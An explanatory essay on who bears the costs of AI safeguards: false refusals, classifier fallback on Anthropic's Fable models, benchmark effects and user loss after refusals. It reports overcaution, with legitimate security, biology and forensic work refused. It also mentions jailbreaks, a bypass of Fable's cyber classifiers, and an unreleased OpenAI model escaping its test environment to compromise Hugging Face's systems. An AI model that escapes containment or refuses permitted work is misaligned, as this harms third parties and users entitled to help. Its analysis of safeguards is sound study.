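# Who pays for AI safeguards that mainly protect people other than the user

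## Which safeguards protect people other than the user

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits, records or marks what an AI model does in order to prevent harm. The companies that run or release large models (providers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) use several at once. The model declines some requests, filters stop others, and the company reviews past use for signs of abuse. Some of these measures are meant to protect the user, but many are meant to protect third parties, who are affected by an AI system but neither use nor provide it. Measures that protect third parties place a burden on the user that is usually small but occasionally large.

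Techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes one such burden on users in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that a one-line change would fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers an exemption for security work, but techtipsy objected to the terms: several business days of waiting, a passport or identity card, the loss of any special data-retention arrangement, and no certainty of approval. The engineer instead used models such as GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the provider). It confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the fix.

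This is one angry customer's account, and techtipsy does not say which step triggered the block. The step matters because Anthropic restricts some kinds of security work more than others. It lets anyone use its generally available models to review code, patch known issues and search for flaws in their own code, but warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis or the validation of exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and proving that a flaw is real often requires writing one.

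Defenders have a good reason to want that proof. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm a bug is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The bug may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. But the working example that lets an engineer test a patch would also give an intruder a ready-made way in. The programmer Willison (2026) endorses the argument that removing a model's ability to produce such examples would make it worse at fixing bugs. So a filter that blocks intruders based only on the text of their requests will sometimes block engineers too.

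### How the main safeguards work

Trained refusal is the oldest of the common safeguards. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings, so that it tends to help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones. They also attack it with jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model ignore its safeguards) and train it to resist them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this effective in the *International AI Safety Report*, but note that attackers keep finding new ways through. Refusals benefit potential victims, but a user whose harmless request is refused loses an answer and the time it takes to rephrase, and may feel insulted, since a refusal implies suspicion. Some developers go further and try to remove a capability by filtering the training data or training the model to "unlearn" a subject. That takes the capability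 away from every user, including those with a good use for it.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the company's own classifiers. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available line, and classifiers check every request to it for three subjects: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. A blocked request can go to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Currently, Opus 5 takes the biology and AI-development requests, and the older Opus 4.8 takes the cybersecurity ones. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Business customers using the programming interface must set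 up fallback themselves. Until they do, the request is blocked without being sent to another model.

With fallback, the user mostly loses capability, and some users lose more than others. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The biology classifier is broad enough that Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development for now, a limit that heavily affects one profession and has almost no effect on most other users. When Fable 5 came out in June, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the company would at first block some harmless requests. Filters also cost the provider money because they need extra computing power, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

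Fallback can also happen without the user's knowledge. At launch, Fable 5 passed some AI-development requests to a weaker model without telling users. Fortune (2026) found the practice described in the model's system card, a long document of safety disclosures. After researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible. Until then, affected users got a weaker model than the one they had chosen and could not measure what they lost.

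Misuse monitoring means examining stored or live use for signs of abuse, often across many sessions. It can detect patterns that no single request reveals, and the provider can then close the account. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse remains hard to detect and that enforcement can hinder useful safety research. Monitoring also reduces privacy, even for people it never flags, because the provider has to see or keep their records to search them. This matters most to business customers with trade secrets. Many of them want zero data retention, an agreement that the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them, which prevents the provider from searching their past use for patterns of abuse.

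A watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable pattern showing that AI made a piece of content. In text, it is usually a slight bias in word choice; in images and audio, it is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound wave. Watermarks protect readers, viewers and anyone else a fake might deceive. They don't slow the user down or noticeably change the output, but the user may lose some privacy about how the work was made, and may lose standing if an employer or teacher thinks less of marked work. Watermarks can also be forged or removed, according to Bengio and colleagues. A forged mark would put the stigma on someone who never used the system.

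Verified access lifts some safeguards for people who prove who they are and why they need it. At Anthropic, professionals can apply to do risky security work that has legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. No self-service application unlocks work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic still prohibits approved users from extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, and warns them that its filters may stop permitted work. InternetUA reports that security professionals have complained of this, saying the same request may get a full answer one day, a trimmed one the next and a refusal the day after. Professionals with verified access regain capability, but they have to wait for approval and hand over personal documents, and the provider pays for the reviews. Third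 parties remain protected against anonymous attackers and benefit from whatever the professionals secure.

### Whom each safeguard protects

When a chatbot answers a message about suicide with a supportive reply and a crisis line number, it protects the user. The user may find the reply clumsy or intrusive, but the same person bears that burden and gets the benefit, so there is little question of how to divide them between people.

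Safeguards against weapons, intrusion and intimate images of real people benefit almost entirely people other than the user. A fake intimate image, for example, harms one identifiable person, who may never have opened an account with the provider. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies' frontier safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will manage severe risks, put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery than on catastrophic harms.

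Many safeguards protect both the user and other people. For example, confining an AI agent to a sandbox (a closed environment from which it can affect little else) protects the user's files and the websites that the agent might have damaged, but it also limits what the agent can do.

A rough test for most safeguards is whether users would turn them off for themselves if doing so changed nothing for anyone else. The more users who would do so while hoping that strangers could not, the more the safeguard protects others. Many people would leave the crisis-line reply on, but almost every legitimate virologist would turn off the biology classifier.

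Safeguards also protect providers. A company whose model refuses to undress strangers in photographs avoids lawsuits and scandal as well as preventing harm to those strangers. Some blocks mainly protect the provider. Anthropic stops requests that try to extract Fable's reasoning, with no fallback, and has a classifier for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. The public may also benefit, since a copied model might lack the original's safeguards, but the clearest benefit is to the company that paid for the original.

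It is harder to tell whom the limits on AI development protect, because a provider's stated reason for a safeguard does not establish who benefits from it. If the purpose is to slow the development of AI that improves itself, everyone benefits. But Anthropic's limits place the burden on outside developers, some of whom compete with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, doubted that this was the right place for it. In a post that Fortune quotes, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access, which would shift the burden to the leading provider.

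### Why buyers rarely pay for a stranger's safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. When a provider sells access to a model and the buyer uses it to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's loss doesn't appear in either party's accounts. Neither does the benefit of a safeguard that prevents the break-in. Buyers do notice false alarms, in which a safeguard treats a harmless request as harmful, so they have a reason to choose the model with fewer of them when two models are otherwise equally good.

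Suppose a safeguard costs each of one million users $2 a year in lost time and prevents $5 million of harm a year. It is worth having, because its total cost is $2 million. But if that harm would have fallen evenly on 100 million people, including the users, each user gets back five cents for $2. The users would vote the safeguard down even if all of them could meet and bargain, because 99% of the benefit goes to people who aren't users.

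Now change one thing and let the million users themselves be the only potential victims. Each gains $5 for $2, and all of them should want the safeguard. Each would do better still with a private exemption, which saves the $2 and keeps practically all of the $5. This is free riding: enjoying a protection that others pay for without contributing to it. If enough people get exemptions on request, attackers get them too and the protection is gone. (Providers face a similar temptation to leave the costly safeguards to their rivals.)

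AI users differ in one respect from the usual examples of externalities, such as a factory that pays for the harm its smoke causes. The engineer with the one-line fix was causing no harm. A small number of attackers cause it, and honest users face the friction because the provider cannot reliably tell them from attackers. The principle that the polluter should pay therefore doesn't help decide what the engineer owes.

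Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) complains on behalf of security teams that guardrails built for the general public obstruct legitimate defence. It calls this friction the "safety penalty" and stresses that attackers don't face it. It proposes that organisations control the safeguards on their own AI. Cisco sells security products, which calls for some caution, and the proposal would give the decision to the party with the least reason to consider harm to outsiders.

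Safeguards can also work against third parties, as in a case Talos describes. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused the forensic request, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the response. Everyone who relied on those systems had an interest in a quick investigation. An assessment of a safeguard should therefore count third parties' losses as well as their gains.

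### The party charged and the party that pays

The formal burden of a safeguard falls on the party named in a law, contract or setting, but the final burden falls on whoever is worse off once everyone has adjusted. Similarly, a shop may hand over a sales tax that its customers largely pay through higher prices.

Anthropic's charges for blocked Fable requests depend on which classifier blocks the request and when. If a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development stops a request before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges for it. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in these categories. It does not charge for a cybersecurity request stopped at the same point. When a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the output so far. A fallback answer from Opus costs extra at Opus's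 rates, minus a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into a second model. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay for both a refusal and a weaker answer from Opus.

Safeguards that burden customers can also cost the provider money. Business customers must accept Fable's data-retention terms or go without Fable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion. If that is right, Anthropic lost some sales because of the terms. The amount is unclear, since Mowshowitz also blames unpopular models, a strong rival product and possibly the season.

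The formal burden fell on the engineer, who lost time and Claude's help. Anthropic lost some business. People kept using the product with a known flaw until another model helped fix it, so part of the final burden fell on the third parties the safeguard was meant to protect.

The table below is a blank form for recording these burdens, with one copy for each safeguard. The formal burden goes in its own column, and every other burden goes in the row of the party that ends up bearing it. Business customers are organisations that buy access to a model for their staff or their own product. The public's row covers effects spread too widely to trace to particular people, such as slower drug research or tax-funded spending. If nobody has measured a burden, "unknown" is a better entry than zero.

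| Party | Formal burden | Time | Capability | Privacy | Money | Stigma | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | | | | | | | |
| Business customers | | | | | | | |
| Providers | | | | | | | |
| Third parties | | | | | | | |
| The public | | | | | | | |

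## Counting false alarms and finding who meets them

Filling in the users' row of that table requires counting the harmless requests a safeguard blocks and finding out whose they are. If the safeguard is a classifier, the count depends on a cut-off that the provider chooses. The classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks everything above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harm but also blocks more harmless work, and only a better classifier can improve both.

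A provider can set a limit on false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on a set of multi-turn conversations, with looser limits on two other test sets. Alternatively, a provider can decide how much harm it is willing to miss and accept the false alarms that follow. An earlier prototype by the same team prioritized resistance to jailbreaks and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Limiting false alarms keeps the product usable but guarantees little protection if the classifier is poor. When a single miss could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to limit missed harm, but this approach fails if the blocks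 drive most honest users away.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a user who gets only slightly past the classifier will usually reach harmless material.

### Why harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A session is a continuous piece of work that may contain many requests. If the classifier stops 95% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, it stops 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless sessions for each harmful one. If all you know about a session is that the classifier stopped it, there is a more than 99% chance that it was harmless.

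A classifier with these numbers isn't necessarily bad. Harmful sessions are so rare that stopping even 1% of the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct stops. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce the harmless sessions stopped to about 500, roughly five for each harmful one, whereas perfect detection would catch only five more harmful sessions. The ratio also depends on how many sessions are harmful, which providers rarely know. If only 10 of the million were, the same classifier would stop about 1,050 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

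Whether 105 false alarms per harmful session caught is too many depends on the harm. That ratio is well worth accepting if each of the 95 sessions caught might have shut down a hospital, but far too high if they would only have produced rude text. The threshold should be set by comparing the extra false alarms with the extra harmful sessions caught, not by the average ratio. If a lower threshold caught 98 harmful sessions instead of 95 but doubled the false-alarm rate to 2%, it would flag another 9,999 harmless sessions, or 3,333 for each extra harmful session caught, while the average would rise only to about 204 to one.

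### Claude Fable 5 from June to November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a deliberately large safety margin. It said requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation would go to Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

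Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that to be enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the new model could do real scientific work. For instance, it predicted better than specialised models how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps people design gene therapies, but it might also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

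Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This is a fairly strong argument if delay was the only alternative, because biologists would have had Opus 4.8 either way and most other people got a better model sooner. It is a weaker reason to leave the blocks in place for long, because biologists then miss more of what the model could do for them.

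Complaints came quickly. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable had passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. AI researchers objected to the hidden limits on AI development, which Anthropic soon made visible. That change risked more false alarms. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be more robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. A spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers.

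False alarms then rose in ordinary programming. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only got Fable to do routine defensive work and, in one case, to write a demonstration of an exploit. Every other model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the new classifier flagged more of programmers' harmless work while barely protecting anyone from attackers, though it may have helped to settle matters with the government.

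In August, Anthropic's staff rewrote the biology rules that the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail, and consulted outside experts before retraining it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and to let clinicians do more with Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

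Anthropic updated its cyber safeguards on 1 September with Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that anyone could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable still blocked the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. The new model was also better at hacking, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the classifiers were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5.

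After these revisions, the classifiers still restrict work in cybersecurity, biology and AI development. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2, released in November, to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine tasks.

The 85% and 60% improvements measure different things. The August figure covers all biology fallbacks, whether or not the request was harmless, while the September figure covers only false positives, which Anthropic defines as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". That definition leaves out many honest people. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) under "high-risk dual use", along with exploit development. The company acknowledges that security professionals do this work routinely, but deliberately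 blocks it because the classifier can't identify who has permission. If a tester with a signed contract is blocked, that is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because the request was harmless. Anthropic doesn't count it as one, so its count could fall to zero while the tester still couldn't use Fable for the job.

### How an average hides the people affected

As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the launch figure of under 5% includes justified blocks, so it sets an upper limit on disruption and isn't a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over sessions, some of which are much longer than others.

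If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* independent requests is $1 - 0.999^n$, or about 4.9% over 50 requests and 26% over 300. Someone who asks an occasional quick question will hardly ever get a false alarm, but a programmer whose agent makes 300 requests a day will get at least one on about one day in four.

But real requests aren't independent. A single file about malware can set off the classifier each time the model reads it, and Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. At a given false-alarm rate per request, this clustering means that fewer sessions contain a false alarm, but the affected sessions contain several.

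An average can also hide a much higher rate in a small profession. Suppose biologists account for 20,000 of 1,000,000 sessions. If the classifier stops 18,000 of their sessions and 32,000 of everyone else's, the overall rate is 5%, but the rate is 90% for biologists and 3.3% for everyone else.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June, gives a rough idea of how unevenly the launch classifiers blocked harmless questions across subjects. The tester gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%. They blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

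The 36% means little by itself because it depends on how many subjects close to biology the tester chose. The tester also emphasizes that school biology did worse than virology, but with so few questions, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. Chance can't plausibly explain the contrast between biology and mathematics, though. So at launch, a biology teacher may well have found Fable nearly unusable for lessons even though the average stayed under 5%.

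Averages also sometimes improve because affected users take their work elsewhere. A biologist who gives up on Fable no longer adds blocked sessions to the total. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, from the cloud storage company Box, recommends sending security work straight to Opus 4.8 rather than waiting for a fallback mid-task. This is sensible advice for a customer, but everyone who follows it lowers Fable's fallback rate without getting any more use out of Fable.

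### Benchmark scores with the safeguards on

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, can show how much of a model's ability reaches its users if the testers report what happened to blocked tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, collects several independent tests of Fable 5. Some testers let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked tasks, and others counted each block as a failure.

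Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and 55.56% when blocks counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the index mostly covers other subjects.

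The blended score applies to people who use Anthropic's own apps, where fallback is automatic, and the lower score applies to business customers who haven't set up fallback. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only a blended result for its main index. Fable came first with 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8, but Opus had answered roughly 8% of the tasks in place of Fable, most of them science questions.

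The results of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, are harder to interpret. Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. On those it handled alone, Fable passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where the safeguards brought in Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. This gap of 5.2 points doesn't reliably measure the safeguards' effect on performance, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others to begin with. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, the overall pass rate would be 21.0%, but the reported rate is 22.0%.

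A cleaner test would run the same tasks with the classifiers on and off. Outside testers couldn't do this because Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation ran no verified test because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions. All these scores predate the August and September revisions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that the provider can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score with safeguards on can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

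### What classifiers cost to run

The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Together they added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That version covered only chemical weapons. The same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. False alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, an earlier example of the unevenness in Fable's blocks.

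*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that uses far less compute because it checks traffic in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model has already computed that activity to answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than directly to a refusal. The next table compares four versions. Its last column shows how many serious weaknesses hired attackers found per million attempts.

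| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

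The last version cost the least and held up best, although the final column is based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. It refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it, so some of the saving came from serving users less well.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system needs roughly 1% extra computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop" from the original system. The 87% probably overstates the improvement because it compares 0.05% of queries with 0.38% of conversations, and one conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measure both systems per query, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

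Fable's cyber classifiers also use a probe followed by a second classifier. If they are similarly cheap to run, most of the burden of this safeguard now falls on the harmless users it stops rather than on the provider's computing budget. The newer system's low refusal rate also suggests that Fable's false alarms result more from how much Anthropic decided to block than from limits of the technology. The two rates are measured in different units. The newer system's 0.05% per query is about 1% of sessions if each session has 20 independent queries, while Fable's figure at launch was just under 5% of sessions.

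### Which rates to publish

A provider that wants outsiders to be able to judge the burden should publish four rates, because each can hide something that another reveals.

| Rate | What it is good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | Comparing two classifiers | Small risks that add up in long sessions |
| Per session | Estimating how often work is interrupted | Whether a session had one block or twenty |
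| Per field | Finding subjects in which the model is nearly unusable | The difference between a student and a professional |
| Per user group | Finding who bears the burden | People who have already stopped using the model |

Counting blocks is easy, but somebody has to judge which of them were false alarms. Exam questions are known to be harmless and anyone can rerun the test, but they don't look much like real work. Reviewing a sample of real use is more realistic but sacrifices some privacy. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of them the new classifiers blocked. Using older models' traffic was a good choice because it includes work that people may no longer bring to Fable. However, a language model may make the same mistakes as the classifiers, so human experts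 should check some of its judgments.

Business customers can collect part of this evidence themselves. Box advises them to record their fallback rate. They can use it to see which kinds of work the classifiers affect and later to support a request for wider access.

Every published rate needs a date, the classifier version and a definition of a false alarm. A useful entry, with invented figures, might read: "In October, version 3 of the biology classifier stopped 0.1% of requests and 2% of sessions. It stopped 1% of sessions about everyday health and 85% of those about virology. Among professional virologists the figure was 92%. Reviewers judged 90% of the stopped virology sessions harmless. They counted any request with a legitimate purpose as harmless, even if the classifier is meant to block it."

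## Measuring what a refusal costs users and providers

A count of false alarms doesn't measure how much each one harms the user, or how often one makes a customer leave. Comparing how often people keep chatting after a refusal and after an answer isn't a reliable measure of the provider's loss. People who get refusals tend to have asked different things, and many would have left after one message whatever the model replied.

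This comparison can be very misleading. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found that users of Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

A randomised experiment would be more reliable, but the provider would have to answer some risky requests it normally refuses. Companies that build products on another firm's model can't run such an experiment, because they don't control the model's refusals. Kireyev instead looked for refusals that had happened by chance.

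### Chance refusals as a natural experiment

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with exactly the same request, for an episode of a children's film series in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. If only chance determines whether the model refuses in conversations like these, any difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal.

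The treatment, $T$, is 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The outcome, $Y$, is 1 if the user then sends another message and 0 otherwise. Kireyev wants to know

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is what the user would do after a refusal, $Y(0)$ is what the same user would do after an answer, and $E$ is the average. The condition $T = 1$ restricts that average to conversations in which the model refused. For those conversations, the log records $Y(1)$ but not $Y(0)$, so the hard part is estimating how many of these users would have continued if the model had answered.

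Matching pairs refused conversations with answered ones that opened with nearly identical prompts. Kireyev measures similarity with an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and with a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Matching is easy to understand but leaves much of the data unused. For the open-weight model Vicuna-13b, it produced only 61 close pairs from 537 refusals.

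Kireyev's main method, a doubly robust estimate, uses every conversation. One statistical model predicts from the prompt how likely the user is to carry on after an answer, which fills in the missing $Y(0)$. Another predicts how likely the chatbot is to refuse that prompt. The method uses the second prediction to give extra weight to answered conversations that look like refused ones, then corrects the first model's predictions using its errors on those conversations. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right. But it still assumes that nothing missing from the embedding and the risk score affects both refusals and users' decisions to carry on.

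For one of the nine refused conversations about the film, the method predicted a 29% chance that the user would have carried on after an answer. The user left, so the conversation adds a shortfall of 0.29. The user who got the episode also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of carrying on. This suggests that the predictions for such prompts are too high, which lowers the estimated loss. The average loss over the refused conversations in that log is 13.4 percentage points.

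### How many users stopped after a refusal

Kireyev used two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 research demonstration, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that offered OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Together they cover 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log, and 13 of those combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. The analysis excludes prompts with practically no moderation risk. Samples marked "risky" in the table contain only prompts with some risk, though the threshold is low. The last column is calculated from figures in Kireyev's check for labelling errors.

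| Model | Log | Change in users carrying on, percentage points (95% interval) | Share of expected follow-ups lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 32% |
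| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 24% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | unclear |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | unclear |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | unclear |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | unclear |
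| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | unclear |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | unclear |

In seven of the 13 combinations, refusals caused a statistically significant drop in the number of conversations in which the user sends another message. The estimated drops range from 2,900 to 17,400 per 100,000 refused conversations, and the seven uncertainty intervals extend further, from 1,400 to 28,300.

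In the risky GPT-4o sample, about 10% of users would have written again after an answer, and about 7% did so after a refusal. The drop is only about three percentage points because most conversations were going to end anyway, but the refusals drove away nearly three in ten of the users who would have continued.

The other six results show no distinguishable effect, but some are much more precise than others. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini rules out a loss of one point or more, while the interval for GPT-4o mini in the risky sample runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a small gain.

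The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. The loss therefore depends partly on who uses the model and for what, which makes the table a poor ranking of models. The apparent improvement from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024 is also uncertain, because the intervals overlap heavily and different people used each version.

### When carrying on is a bad sign

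GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, since its users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal. To find out why, Kireyev had a language model classify what people wrote next. In this log, 41% of follow-ups were blank, and 78% of the rest either repeated the request or escalated it with jailbreak-style tactics. These users were persisting with their requests rather than accepting the refusal.

The pattern was similar across the 13 combinations. After a refusal, users retried the request in 58% of follow-ups with text and escalated it in another 20%. The retries mean little by themselves, because users also repeated or refined the request in 83% of follow-ups after an ordinary answer. Escalation and complaints are more informative because both were more common after refusals than after answers (20% versus 6.5% for escalation, and 8% versus 1% for complaints). If some of the users who continue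 are only arguing with the model, the loss of satisfied users is probably larger than the table shows.

A few people who appear many times in the data can also make a result look more certain than it is. If Kireyev had treated every GPT-3.5 Turbo conversation as independent, the interval would have run from +6.0 to +10.3, which would have looked like strong evidence that refusals keep users engaged. Accounting for repeat users made the margin of error more than six times as wide.

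### What one more message leaves out

The study measures only whether the user sent one more message, which is weak evidence of whether anyone cancelled an account. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. In one pair, apparently the same person asked the same question twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the method counted a loss even though this person came back to the provider.

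Re-engagement can also understate how much a refusal harms the user. An engineer whose employer pays for only one model may carry on after every refusal because there is no alternative, and re-engagement doesn't measure the time that engineer loses. It is therefore a better guide to the provider's risk of losing usage than to how much the user loses.

Hidden differences between conversations could also bias the results. The embedding may, for example, miss some feature of a prompt that makes the model refuse and is also more common among users who tend to leave. For four of the seven losses, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within matched pairs to make the matched result statistically insignificant. The other three (Vicuna-13b, GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 and GPT-4o in the risky sample) are less robust to such a feature. When Kireyev used a different classifier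 to identify refusals, all the losses except Vicuna-13b's remained significant.

The models are all old. The newest, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025. The users were largely enthusiasts and testers writing in English. A company should therefore use the method rather than the numbers. Labeling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

The method may suit trained refusals better than classifiers such as those on Anthropic's Fable. A classifier that reads only the request normally gives identical text the same score, leaving no chance variation to study. Kireyev found a milder form of this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts. Its refusals were so predictable that the estimate, a loss of 24.5 points, was too imprecise to include, so the strictest safeguards may be the hardest to assess from logs.

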